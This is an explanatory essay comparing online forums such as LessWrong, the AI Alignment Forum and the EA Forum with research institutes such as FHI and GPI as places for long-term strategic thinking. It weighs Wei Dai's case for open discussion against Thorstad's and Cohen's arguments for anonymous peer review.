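# Online forums and formal institutes as places for long-term strategic thinking

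## The forums and institutes compared

Since the 1990s a fairly small group of people has tried to think carefully about humanity's long-term future. They ask whether it could end early, how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might affect it, and what anyone should do now as a result. They have worked mostly on online forums and at research institutes. The forums are public websites where members post essays, comment and vote. The central ones are LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. The institutes, some inside universities and some outside, pay people to study the same questions. People disagree about which setting serves this kind of thinking better. They dispute where the well-known ideas first appeared, how fast others answered them, which process catches more errors, and who gets credit and a hearing.

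### Strategic ideas and why they are hard to check

A strategic idea is a concept or argument about what matters most for humanity's long-term future and what to do about it. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that someone who wants as much good as possible overall should put safety well ahead of speed in reaching the universe's vast resources. Those resources could one day support worthwhile lives, and every year of delay wastes some of them. But even a very long delay would lose only a small fraction, while a catastrophe that ended humanity would lose them all. Existential risks are catastrophes of this sort, in which humanity either dies out early or survives but loses its long-term potential.

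Arguments about long-term strategy typically reverse partway through. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes the search for "crucial considerations", points that radically change which course of action looks best. Missing one can make the advice wrong in direction, not just in degree, so checking matters a great deal, but it is also unusually difficult.

One reason is a lack of data. There are no past human extinctions to count, and the record of near misses is biased because people can only look back on a history they survived. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg also pointed out that a risk calculation may be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator destroys the planet, and suppose one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. The overall risk is the risk if the calculation is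 sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed times the chance that it is flawed. Unless the risk in the flawed case is below about one in a million, the second term outweighs the first, and the one-in-a-billion figure is close to useless. When they applied this reasoning to real accelerators, they found the earlier safety analysis somewhat flawed.

These questions don't belong to any settled discipline either. A claim about AI and extinction may draw on computer science, economics, ethics and probability theory, and few people can referee all of it. Sandberg notes that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in an existing discipline. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford and where Sandberg worked, began with none of these.

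Feedback is also slow. In a 1997 paper, Bostrom estimated that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Testing that forecast could take up to 27 years, and it concerned only hardware. Many strategic ideas lead to no prediction that anyone alive could test, so criticism by other people is the main check on them. Forums and institutes organise that criticism in very different ways.

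### From mailing lists to forums

The forums descend from email lists, including that of the Extropians, a 1990s group that *A double feature on the Extropians* calls "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians" (transhumanists hope to use technology to go beyond present human limits). According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the list carried about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects from cryonics and nanotechnology to morality and AI. Its members included the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the cryptography writer Wei Dai, Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later started LessWrong.

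Around 2001 Yudkowsky set up his own list, SL4, but it frustrated him. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* says that he thought his correspondents reasoned badly, tried without success to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), and largely withdrew to work on AI safety alone. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he decided to teach reasoning first and find researchers among those who learned it. In November 2006 he and Hanson became the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a new group blog about human bias. In February 2009 his posts there became the first content on LessWrong, a community site where readers could write too, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Some of the first LessWrong users came from SL4.

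LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day, and then lost much of its activity. Prominent writers left for their own blogs, and others put their time into organisations and the growing community around San Francisco. By 2016 some people were calling the site dead. A team under Oliver Habryka took over in 2017 and rebuilt the site, which now had full-time developers for the first time and not just volunteers. LessWrong dates its recovery from that relaunch.

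The same team built the AI Alignment Forum for technical research on alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, a test version opened on 10 July 2018 and the full site on 29 October, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site from about 2015. The EA Forum has a separate origin, dating from 2014, and belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out the best ways of doing good and act on them.

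### The three forums in 2025 and 2026

All three sites work in much the same way. A member publishes an essay, anywhere from a few paragraphs to a book chapter long, and readers reply in branching comment threads. Readers also vote posts and comments up or down, which produces a score called karma. Users build up karma from the votes on what they write, and votes from users with more karma count for more. The sites are alike partly because the EA Forum and LessWrong ran on the same code for years. They stopped sharing it only recently, as CEA's *EA Forum Update* explained in June 2026.

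LessWrong is the largest of the three and the broadest, with posts on reasoning, science and society as well as many on AI. Its operator, called Lightcone Infrastructure since 2021, is a charity in Berkeley, California, that also runs a conference campus. In its December 2025 appeal for donations, Lightcone reported nearly twice as many LessWrong users as in earlier years and about 65% more visits and page views. It had a reason to present the site favourably, but it also reported that submissions had more than tripled and that many broke the site's policy on AI-written text, so moderators spent far more of their time rejecting material. Volume is therefore a poor guide to how much thinking goes on there. Of the 748 posts in November 2025, about 212 came from a single residency programme, whose 41 writers had to publish every day. Those posts were still popular with readers, averaging 50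 karma against 27.8 for the rest.

Donors pay for all this, and fewer large ones remain. By mid-2022, according to the EA Forum's tally, three funders had given LessWrong and its parent about $5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the most, a little over $2.3 million, while the Future Fund had given $2 million and Open Philanthropy $760,000. The Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, closed when FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, no longer makes grants to Lightcone Infrastructure. The remaining sources are private individuals and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which covers only part of the cost. Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) has shown $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that minimum.

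The AI Alignment Forum is a small, selective forum built on top of LessWrong. It launched with between 50 and 100 members, drawn from FHI, AI companies and other research groups, and its founders intended membership to grow slowly. Everything members post there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can reply. Members and administrators can also promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. Karma on the two sites is separate. According to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by August 2021. Lightcone still runs the site, so the Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's financial position. A board with members from the main research organisations oversees major decisions.

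The EA Forum covers more practical ground. It carries research on existential risk and AI, along with posts on global health and farm animals, charities' announcements, job advertisements and arguments about the movement itself. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that depends on donors, runs the forum and pays its staff. *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025) reports that usage fell steadily from early 2023 to the end of 2024, though it was then still above its early 2022 level. Part of the fall may therefore have been the end of an unusual boom. Usage held steady in the first half of 2025, according to CEA's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025).

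The staff shrank over the same period from about five full-time posts to two, and then to a little over one and a half in 2026, according to *Moving on from the EA Forum* (Cheng, 2026). Sarah Cheng, who had run the site for about two years, left in July 2026 with some regrets. CEA had wanted the forum to grow, but Cheng came to prefer a smaller, healthier one after noticing that "drama" drew the most activity and produced the worst comment threads. Better software did surprisingly little to stop the decline. Cheng's successor, Toby Tremlett, has been working on a direction centred more on ideas, and Cheng expected CEA's strategy from 2027 to support that kind of work more.

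Both forum operators have staff to pay, and a few people's decisions or one bad year of fundraising could change or close either site.

### University institutes and independent institutes

A university institute is a research centre that belongs to a university and follows its rules on hiring, money and contracts. FHI was the model for this field. It opened in 2005 as a three-year project funded by the technology entrepreneur James Martin, and for its first few years had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Its staff peaked at about 40 just before the pandemic. By then Open Philanthropy had become its main funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with the university's philosophy faculty.

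Oxford had a second such centre, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018 and worked in philosophy, economics and psychology. GPI aimed to get established academics interested in questions their disciplines had neglected, while FHI's work ranged more widely. GPI held 20 academic workshops and ran fellowships for young researchers. According to its closing summary, it shut at the end of July 2025. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which began in 2012, has outlasted both. Its founding executive director was FHI's former administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

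An independent institute has its own legal identity and usually depends on donations. The oldest in this field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started in 2017 as an FHI programme on how governments and companies should handle AI, grew into FHI's largest team, and left the university in 2021. Forethought, a newer non-profit, studies how to get through the transition to a world with AI systems far more capable than people. It reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it had money for its basic budget until mid-December 2026, and asked for $3.9 million more.

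Ten years ago, a researcher who wanted a salary for long-term strategic thinking would naturally have looked to Oxford. Both Oxford institutes have since closed, and CSER appears to be the only one of the three university centres still operating. Most current activity seems to be in independent bodies such as MIRI, GovAI and Forethought, which are not bound by university rules but depend on donors much as the forums do.

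### Peer review, working papers and preprints

Institutes publish in several forms, which go through different amounts of checking. The traditional check is peer review. An author sends a manuscript to a journal, and an editor either rejects it at once or asks a few experts, called referees, to assess it. Referees usually stay anonymous, and many philosophy journals also hide the author's name from them. After the referees give their advice, the editor rejects the paper, asks for changes or accepts it. Academic presses and many conferences use a similar process. The refereed version of an idea is the one that has passed this process.

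A working paper is a finished paper that an institute or an author releases before peer review, or without it. Some working papers later appear in journals. The closing list of the Global Priorities Institute has 40 titles on the ethics of future generations, of which 26 had appeared, or were about to appear, in journals or edited academic books. The other 14 were still working papers or technical reports, including one from 2019 by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen.

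Preprints are papers that authors put on a public server such as arXiv before peer review. The server's moderators screen out off-topic or plainly unfit material but do not judge whether the argument is sound. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord released a preprint arguing that an apparently empty universe should not be surprising, given how little anyone knows about the origins of life. Sandberg was still citing it as a preprint in 2024.

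A forum post has been checked less than any of these when it appears. Criticism comes afterwards, in public, from whichever readers choose to comment, whereas a journal's referees review papers privately before publication.

### How far the two sides overlap

The forums and the institutes have always overlapped. LessWrong, the largest forum in the field, grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that was an outreach project of FHI, a university institute. Sandberg lists the blog among FHI's early activities and cites the institute's own news page from 2007. LessWrong's histories of itself mention Hanson and Yudkowsky but leave out FHI. Both accounts can be right, because Hanson was an FHI research associate, while Yudkowsky, who wrote much of what became LessWrong, belonged to a different organisation. FHI's founder had also been a member of the Extropians list.

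People and work have continued to move between the forums and the institutes. Institute staff post on the forums, and the Alignment Forum recruited its first members largely from institutes and AI companies. Lightcone built the website for the book that MIRI's researchers published in 2025. That year, the EA Forum held a competition for essays on longtermism, the view that the long-run future deserves great moral weight (Tremlett and Cheng, 2026, *What do you want to see from the Forum team this year?*). The competition shared its title with *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume that GPI researchers edited for Oxford University Press. Open Philanthropy funded both FHI and LessWrong.

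The overlap between forums and institutes makes it hard to compare them simply by counting each side's successes. If a researcher on an Oxford salary tries out an argument in a comment thread, improves it over lunch with colleagues and publishes it in a journal, the paper could count as a success for all three settings, and it gives little clue to what each contributed. Even in FHI's official history, Sandberg quotes a LessWrong comment by someone at FHI to explain why the institute's early research was so scattered.

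## The case for working in open forums

Supporters of open forums think long-term questions get better answers when people work on them in public, where anyone can read, object and join in. Wei Dai, the cryptography writer from the Extropians list, has argued for this more fully than most. In 1998 Dai published one of the first designs for a digital currency recorded in a shared public ledger, and has since done research without joining a university or institute. Dai thinks commenting on forums makes people better researchers, and that open discussion is better than refereeing at separating good work from bad.

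### Commenting as a way of doing research

In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), Dai recommended that others take part in forums as a way of doing research. Dai had once been embarrassed to tell people that an "independent researcher" mostly commented on other people's posts, but Dai's best ideas had come from mailing lists and forums.

Dai found that commenting took little willpower and felt more like play than work, though writing full posts was harder. Dai thought this benefit was the least likely to hold for other people, which seems right. Some readers shared Dai's experience, but when Dai asked in another post, *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019), why so many alignment researchers stayed off LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, several people answered that comments took too much time.

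People also discover what they don't know by commenting. Someone who reads a post intending to question it soon notices what background knowledge it assumes, and not wanting to look stupid is a good reason to learn it. Commenting also helps people keep up with new work. Dai had not been following Stuart Armstrong's work on counterfactual oracles, which are question-answering AI systems that earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so they gain nothing by manipulating the reader. Dai read the latest posts after a contest on the subject made Dai want to take part.

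Forums also help people develop and explain new ideas. Arguments that Dai wrote in reply to one post often applied more widely, and Dai expanded them into separate posts. Following many threads let Dai combine other people's half-finished ideas, as with updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice. Sometimes Dai applied an idea from one subject to another. The "human safety problem", for example, is the worry that people, like AI systems, may fail badly in unfamiliar situations. Commenters who argue with other researchers also learn what those researchers already believe, which makes it easier to explain a new idea to them.

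One commenter pointed out that colleagues chatting in an office get nearly all of these benefits too. Places like MIRI, FHI and OpenAI had perhaps 30 to 150 researchers thinking about a wide range of subjects, so the forum mainly helped people who worked elsewhere. Dai answered that a forum lets one person follow far more lines of research than an office does. It is also easy to skip a dull post, whereas looking bored at a workshop hurts people's feelings. The objection still seems good for people who have such an office, though Dai did not have one.

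Dai's evidence is mostly Dai's own career, and it is hard to tell how much the forums contributed. Dai once wrote that UDT would probably not exist without the forums, which supplied motivation and feedback. But in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), Dai gave most of the credit to a habit, learned in cryptography, of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, and to freedom from the pressures of a job. Both accounts can be true, but other people could comment just as much and benefit much less.

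### Publishing first and judging afterwards

Dai made an older argument about referees in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, posted shortly before LessWrong's relaunch in 2017. Some people had argued that peer review saves time because, without it, cranks and long-refuted ideas would swamp researchers. Dai replied that LessWrong readers coped well enough. They could judge posts in their own specialty directly and use votes and other people's comments to judge the rest.

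Dai saw two advantages in open forums. Every specialist can see all the new work in the field, and only one has to spot a promising piece and point it out to the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each specialist has a 10% chance of seeing the merit in an unusual idea, independently of the rest. If a journal needs two referees to agree, the chance that both see its merit is 1%. If 30 specialists read it on a forum, the chance that at least one does is about 96%. Bad ideas are also more likely to find a supporter this way, so readers have to reject them through votes and comments.

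The other advantage is that commenters write in public, so unlike anonymous referees, they lose some reputation if their criticism is careless. Dai noted that some academics were also moving towards review after publication, but found it troubling that they were so slow when the technology had existed for a decade or more.

The founders of the AI Alignment Forum reasoned similarly. In its 2021 guide, they accepted that a journal or conference might once have been the best way to get researchers talking. But they now preferred a forum, with immediate publication, links that anyone can share, and "distributed rating of quality", in which many readers judge the work instead of a few referees. They called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet settled on shared problems and methods. An editor in such a field has no agreed standard to apply. The founders also wanted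 to bring in new people. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that a field needs specialist discussion but also somewhere for potential researchers to prove themselves.

More recent reporting supports the point about speed. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the field moves too quickly for peer-reviewed publication, and most machine learning researchers have largely given up journals for preprint servers. Some safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time on papers at all. Preprints also appear within days, so speed alone doesn't favour forums over them, but forums add replies from readers.

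Taken together, the case depends on four premises:

- The field is short of ideas, not papers.
- Some useful contributors have no academic credentials.
- Public criticism works better than private reports to an editor.
- Anyone can follow a public exchange and add to it.

Commenters on these posts raised objections that bear on all four. They also argued about whether open discussion would still work if money depended on it.

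### Whether the field is short of ideas

The claim about ideas came from a researcher who partly disagreed with Dai. The researcher wrote that in many fields, ideas are common and nobody knows which ones matter, so the most useful work is to show that one of them is viable and important. That often takes far more time alone than a comment or post does. Alignment seemed to the researcher to be an exception, "more ideas-bottlenecked than paper-bottlenecked", at least for now. Dai agreed that the advice would not suit every field, and added that people could comment a little more without making it their main way of working.

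Another reader suggested that forums could also sort good ideas from bad, since an idea that survives many critics is probably a good one. The researcher replied that people could debate a city's population on a forum, or they could do a census. Likewise, machine learning researchers can argue over whether a change to a model will help, or they can try it.

The census example is less persuasive for strategic ideas, because nobody can test many of them. It is quite persuasive for technical work, and more so than in 2019, when another commenter could say that many safety ideas were ahead of the technology needed to try them out. Researchers now often complain of too little access to models, which a forum can't do much about. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told Transformer that many of his colleagues feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced systems, although some company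 employees report having little more access than academics. The premise that ideas are scarce is one researcher's impression, since nobody in the thread offered a way to measure a shortage. It is probably still fair for strategy but rather out of date for experimental work on alignment.

### Contributors without credentials

Dai, for example, submitted a paper to a conference early on, received what Dai remembers as "nonsensical peer review", and decided against an academic career. Dai published ideas on mailing lists and forums instead.

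The Alignment Forum's founders tried to build a path for such people. If members often promote someone's work from LessWrong and give it enough karma, the software recommends that person to the moderators as a possible member.

The forum is only partly open, however. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) says that alignment researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum", and one LessWrong user immediately objected to the "status stratification". Three years later the forum still had roughly as many full members as at its launch. The AI Alignment Forum guide warns that working on alignment professionally, even very well, may not be enough to qualify. But since August 2021 anyone has been able to submit a post directly, without needing a degree or an employer. The administrators promise a decision within three days and at least a sentence of explanation if they reject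 the post, which appears on LessWrong either way.

Cranks can also post in open forums. One academic told Dai that weeding them out took so much effort that academics had given up, as this commenter had on LessWrong. Dai conceded that it might be too much for someone who made a living from other work, and suggested reading only posts with many upvotes or with praise from people they trusted. That would help a busy professor, but somebody else has to read the unsorted posts first. On LessWrong, paid moderators now do much of that work.

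### Public criticism and private reports

A reader of the same post had published a journal article that two anonymous reviewers greatly improved by finding important flaws. The journal required each of them to read it and write a couple of pages. The reader thought the same two people might have ignored the article if it had only been posted online. Dai's system depends on someone being interested enough to comment, while an editor can get a report from a person who would not otherwise have bothered.

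Dai's own history suggests that this is a serious weakness. In the 2025 post, Dai recalled that others had ignored some of these ideas, including arguments made on LessWrong itself, for a decade or two after publication. Hal Finney, another early digital-currency developer, was the only person who seriously tried to understand Dai's first work on decision theory, and his attention was not enough to interest others.

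Public criticism also puts off people whose criticism would be useful. At a research retreat in 2019, Dai found that the vast majority of the alignment researchers there either did not post or comment on the two forums or did so much less than Dai would have liked. Dai had no chance to ask them why, but guessed that they were put off by harsh criticism, downvotes, being ignored, and leaving a public record of being wrong. The last of these complicates Dai's earlier argument that personal consequences guard against careless comments, because those consequences seem to discourage careful people as well. One commenter avoided writing quick replies because they would inevitably contain errors that reflected badly on the commenter.

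Rohin Shah, who wrote one of the Alignment Forum's introductory series, held back for a different reason. Shah thought most of the audience focused strongly on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions (mathematical descriptions of what an agent wants), a viewpoint Shah did not share. Shah thought all of the forum's last 20 or so posts, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, reflected that viewpoint. Shah expected critical comments from these readers to be of little use but would feel obliged to answer them. Another researcher stayed away because karma might pull their research taste towards the LessWrong average.

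Dai encouraged Shah to post anyway, so that the other viewpoint would at least be available, and proposed an easy way to decline to reply. Dai had also suggested trying the Alignment Forum without downvotes. None of these suggestions addresses the main difficulty with distributed rating, which is that a hundred votes may carry little more information than a few if most voters share the same assumptions.

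### Following and extending an exchange

Long comment threads can be hard to follow for anyone who arrives later. The researcher who raised the point about ideas also complained that two people may reach agreement on a forum and leave behind a winding transcript, whereas readers of a paper get a crisp statement of the result. Dai replied that people could turn a discussion into a clear post afterwards, and that traditional research often leaves no public record of how a disagreement ended, or never resolves it at all. The researcher accepted that the problem might be fixable but said that in practice people weren't writing the summaries. In computer science, at least, somebody can usually publish a paper when new evidence settles a question.

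The LessWrong team took this seriously, and one member expected a major effort within a year to make such summaries easier to write. When a reader later checked, the results were mixed. The team had tried tools for turning comments directly into posts and found them clumsy. It had made more progress with edited transcripts, a tagging system meant to grow into a wiki, and a yearly review of old posts. Readers seem to want such summaries. In a survey of 34 early Alignment Forum users, summaries of earlier research scored 3.7 out of 5 for interest, against 4.4 for new theoretical work.

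Some of the most productive exchanges aren't public. Shah and another researcher once moved an Alignment Forum debate to private chat, and Shah estimated that they understood each other about five times faster there. Most of the gain came from instant replies, but not having to write for onlookers also helped. Shah later posted a summary, but doubted that even Shah would be able to follow the original chat two months on. Dai wanted people to publish such transcripts so that others could learn from them and catch mistakes that both sides had missed. That might well slow the exchanges somewhat, since the participants would again be writing for an audience.

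### Money and independence

In a comment on the post about peer review, one reader proposed that a funder such as Open Philanthropy set up a mailing list for academics and award grants based on the discussions. Dai worried that grants could make such lists political and unproductive, since online discussion probably works as well as it does partly because no money is at stake.

Two years later, Dai suggested that organisations support effective forum participants with money or status, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier position. Even if a funder paid people for years of good comments and ignored any single argument, commenters would still know that the funder was reading. Status has some of the same effect even without grants. Dai has admitted to being significantly motivated by status, and in 2025 acknowledged that the status games on forums probably distort thinking in their own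 way.

But few people can afford to work unpaid as Dai does. Dai retired from paid work before 30 on the proceeds of a software product, and regards that kind of independence as impractical or too costly for most people. A forum that doesn't pay contributors will therefore depend largely on people who have private means, spare evenings, or a salary from an institute or company.

Dai's practical advice in 2017 was milder than the post's title. Dai suggested borrowing whatever worked from attempts to reform peer review, keeping several AI safety institutions with different cultures, and not requiring everyone to publish in academic venues to get funding. Dai expected all of these institutions to have bad incentives of some kind, but hoped they would at least not all have the same blind spots.

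## The case for anonymous peer review

Dai was content to let readers sort good work from bad after publication. Supporters of peer review want qualified people to do this before publication, because most readers can't. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has worked at GPI, explains what referees do that forum commenters don't. Michael Cohen, who was a doctoral student in AI safety at FHI, says less about how refereeing works and argues that nearly every other research community has chosen it, and that a small one shouldn't expect to do better without it.

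### What referees do that commenters don't

Thorstad's June 2023 essay starts from the problem that only a few readers of a specialised article can tell whether it is sound and adds anything to earlier work. Journals recruit some of those readers as referees, let them speak freely and act on what they say, so that everyone else can rely on the result.

Journals and academic presses are run independently of the authors and causes they publish, whereas each forum serves a community with its own views. Thorstad thinks this makes it hard to know whether a forum post did well because its argument was good or because readers already agreed with it.

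Review before publication lets an editor keep weak work out and lets the author revise the rest. Thorstad says that comments on a published post can do neither. He is right that they can't keep work out, but forum authors can revise in response to them, though nothing obliges them to. Cohen, for example, added a note to his post after a commenter disputed part of it. Some forum writers show drafts to friends before posting, but so do academics, who treat this as preparation for review, not a replacement for it.

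An editor normally gets at least two reports from reviewers who usually have a doctorate and several publications on the subject. Forum readers decide for themselves whether to comment, and a post may get dozens of commenters or hardly any. When somebody copied Thorstad's essay to the EA Forum, it got one comment.

Some journals hide the author's name even from the editors, so that a famous name can't help. But Thorstad worries most about reviewers whose names are known. Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of some of its reports but tended to tell the authors who their reviewers were. A reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with an author, and with the foundation paying for the review, has good reason to be lenient. Publishing the reviews makes this worse if most readers are committed effective altruists.

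Dai took nearly the opposite view, that critics who sign their names are more careful. Both effects are probably real, but Thorstad's worry seems more serious where a few funders support much of a field.

Forum users, however, can write under pseudonyms, though nobody has to act on what they write. Before FTX collapsed, one entrant in a contest for criticism of effective altruism used a pseudonym to warn about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, but the entry won nothing.

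Referees can persuade an editor to reject a paper or demand changes, often over several rounds. Forum commenters don't have this power, and in practice neither did Open Philanthropy's reviewers. Thorstad had never heard of the foundation dropping a report after bad reviews.

He illustrates the difference with his own work. He spends perhaps four hours on an average blog post, on a subject where he isn't among the leading experts, and nobody vets it. An average paper takes him perhaps four months, on a subject where he is one of them, and referees examine it closely. The two kinds of writing therefore differ in time and expertise as well as in review, and four months' work on a forum post in his own specialty might close much of the gap. But the prospect of strict referees is presumably one reason people spend four months on a paper.

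Thorstad also cites a large survey of researchers in which 93% disagreed that peer review is unnecessary and 89% said it had improved their last published paper. The first figure is not very informative, since most respondents had built careers on refereed work. The second is harder to dismiss, although it leaves out papers that referees kept from being published. He adds two studies in which reviewers' scores correlated with later citations.

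His other argument is that most scholars don't read unrefereed work by effective altruists because they assume it isn't worth reading. His main evidence is that almost any professor at a leading university would say the same. He also cites a critique of Conjecture, an AI safety company. The critics thought that all of Conjecture's public research together fell short of one workshop paper, and they recommended internal peer review. Conjecture called the critique "a hit piece" and declined to answer it in detail.

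The one commenter on the EA Forum copy had a different experience. People had cited the preprint of the commenter's paper 97 times and the refereed version seven times. The commenter could remember only one person objecting to the lack of review, and that was on the EA Forum. But the paper seems to have been about AI progress, a field where researchers routinely read preprints. A moral philosopher with an unrefereed paper would probably find it harder to get readers.

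### Blog posts that bypass existing scholarship

In January 2023, about ten effective altruists made a related complaint in "Doing EA Better", a post of more than 20,000 words. They stayed anonymous to protect their careers and funding. Most of them worked on existential risk, the field they were criticising.

They described how a quick blog post can become an authority. A prominent person with little training in a subject writes a post about it, sometimes after 30 hours of research or less. Other people cite the post and put it on reading lists, and the community comes to regard the topic as dealt with. The author may never have wanted this. Some widely used frameworks had also received little academic scrutiny, such as the practice of ranking problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which guides large funding decisions.

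Their best example comes from disaster research. Work on existential risk often takes one hazard at a time, such as an engineered disease, and estimates how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. According to the post, disaster researchers gave up this approach decades ago. They now pay more attention to vulnerability, meaning whatever makes people and societies easy to harm, partly because reducing it also helps against unforeseen hazards. The group knew of a young effective altruist with a background in disaster research who was repeatedly told to leave that field for AI alignment.

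A referee from disaster studies would almost certainly have asked a writer on existential risk to deal with this work. But a philosophy journal might well have sent the paper to two philosophers, who could have missed the work too. Peer review helps here only if the editor chooses referees from outside the author's circle. The group seems to have recognised this, since it also accepted "genuinely equivalent processes" by outside experts. It thought posts were good for opening a discussion, and that forums were better than universities at letting new people join.

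### Cohen's argument from deference

Cohen takes a different route. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone, so he was no sceptic about the field's main concern. His argument has four premises:

1. When many people try about as hard as you to answer a question, their consensus is more likely to be right than you are.
2. How a community should check its claims is a practical question of this kind.
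3. Nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review, and governments rely on it when they can.
4. Comments and votes on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum don't count as peer review.

He concludes that prestigious peer review is the best institution anyone has invented for finding the truth together, and that a small movement should use it. He offers some reasons why it might work, but says readers should defer to it even if those reasons are wrong.

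One commenter objected that academics often criticise peer review, and that nobody seems to have designed it very deliberately. Cohen replied that critics should compare it with a real alternative, and that a successful institution needn't have been designed carefully. The commenter answered that an institution can succeed by spreading and surviving or by being good at finding the truth, and that the first kind of success is evidence of the second only if something connects them. People might have pushed for the institution because they wanted high-quality research, or it might be easy to replace with something better. The commenter thought neither was true of peer review. Cohen's two points are fair, but neither shows that peer review's survival is evidence that it's good at finding the truth.

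The history mostly supports the commenter. In *Peer Review*, the historian Melinda Baldwin (2020) traces regular refereeing to the Royal Society of London in the 1830s. William Whewell proposed that two fellows should report on each paper and publish their report under their names. He and the other first referee disagreed so strongly that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society soon made the reports confidential and used them to decide what to print. Many leading journals did without referees, a choice Baldwin calls "essentially a logistical one, not an epistemological one". The French Académie des Sciences decided against them for its new journal in 1835 because it wanted to publish quickly, and *Nature* relied on its own editors well into the twentieth century.

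Peer review got its present status much later. After the Second World War, editors had more papers than they could assess and began sending more of them to outside reviewers. In the mid-1970s, members of the US Congress attacked grants made by the National Science Foundation, and one demanded the names of its reviewers. Scientists told a hearing in 1975 that peer review was indispensable to science, and the foundation kept most of its control over grants. Baldwin argues in *In Referees We Trust?* (2026) that this defence helped turn peer review from an optional practice into a mark of trustworthy research.

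Cohen anticipated the objection that peer review is young, and replied that earlier scientists presented their work to their peers in learned societies. But Baldwin found that those societies were mainly protecting their reputations and keeping out anything seditious or heretical. Members in good standing expected easy approval. Concern for quality played some part, since by the late nineteenth century scientists were complaining about bad papers and wanted referees to guard against them. This history weakens Cohen's argument, which depends on communities having chosen peer review because it finds the truth, but it doesn't show that peer review works badly.

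The choice is also less uniform than Cohen suggests. In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) point out that parts of mathematics and physics seem to have a second system, in which people post papers on arXiv and discuss them publicly. They argue that this crowd review is likely to do better than journal review because more people are judging.

A jury theorem shows why the number of reviewers matters. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of judging a paper correctly, independently of the others. A majority vote among three reviewers will be right about 65% of the time, and a vote among 25 about 85%. Cohen's first premise relies on much the same idea, that many judges do better than a few, but a journal usually asks only two or three reviewers.

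The result reverses when reviewers are more often wrong than right. If established researchers prefer work that agrees with their own, each might have only a 40% chance of recognising a good but radical idea. A panel of three would accept it about 35% of the time, and a panel of 25 only about 15%. This could easily happen on a forum with strong shared assumptions, or in a whole discipline.

Cohen's definition of peer review creates another difficulty. He includes cases where everyone with the relevant expertise comes to agree, so that Einstein's general relativity counts. But then public discussion of preprints among physicists would seem to count too. The forums fail to qualify mainly because of who takes part in them, and Cohen does say that their commenters aren't experts and that the community takes too much for granted.

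Even if peer review is best for established disciplines, it might not be best for strategic ideas, which have no settled methods and no obvious pool of referees. Cohen's best reply is that his own paper, which argued that some advanced AI systems would probably kill everyone under certain conditions, passed review at a journal linked to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Outside referees can evidently take such arguments seriously. But this is one fairly technical paper, and a broad argument about humanity's priorities might do worse. Cohen also complained that the forums had largely ignored his theorem about safe AI.

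### Whether the field could have started

The obvious objection to Cohen is that the study of AI risk would never have begun if everyone had waited for peer review. Nearly everybody would have dismissed the early arguments as unsupported, and nobody would have developed them.

Cohen replied that investigating a claim is different from accepting it. Researchers should investigate an unrefereed claim that would matter a great deal if true, and funders can pay them to turn it into a paper. Governments and other decision-makers should wait for the refereed version, or at least for a consensus of experienced academics. A president who came across LessWrong before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and decided not to base policy on it would have made an unfortunate mistake, but would have been following a rule that usually works well, and researchers could have continued investigating.

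This answers the objection as stated, but a government that waits may lose years, and Cohen accepts that risk without trying to measure it. The reply also makes forums important, since somebody has to publish the unrefereed claims that researchers investigate.

Cohen's distinction is most useful as a criticism of how the forums work now. He describes a post that makes a claim seem plausible, so researchers call it "worth looking into". Others hear this so often that they start to think the claim is probably true, and soon people are doing research that assumes it. This can happen without anyone being careless, and no one ever has to defend the claim to outsiders.

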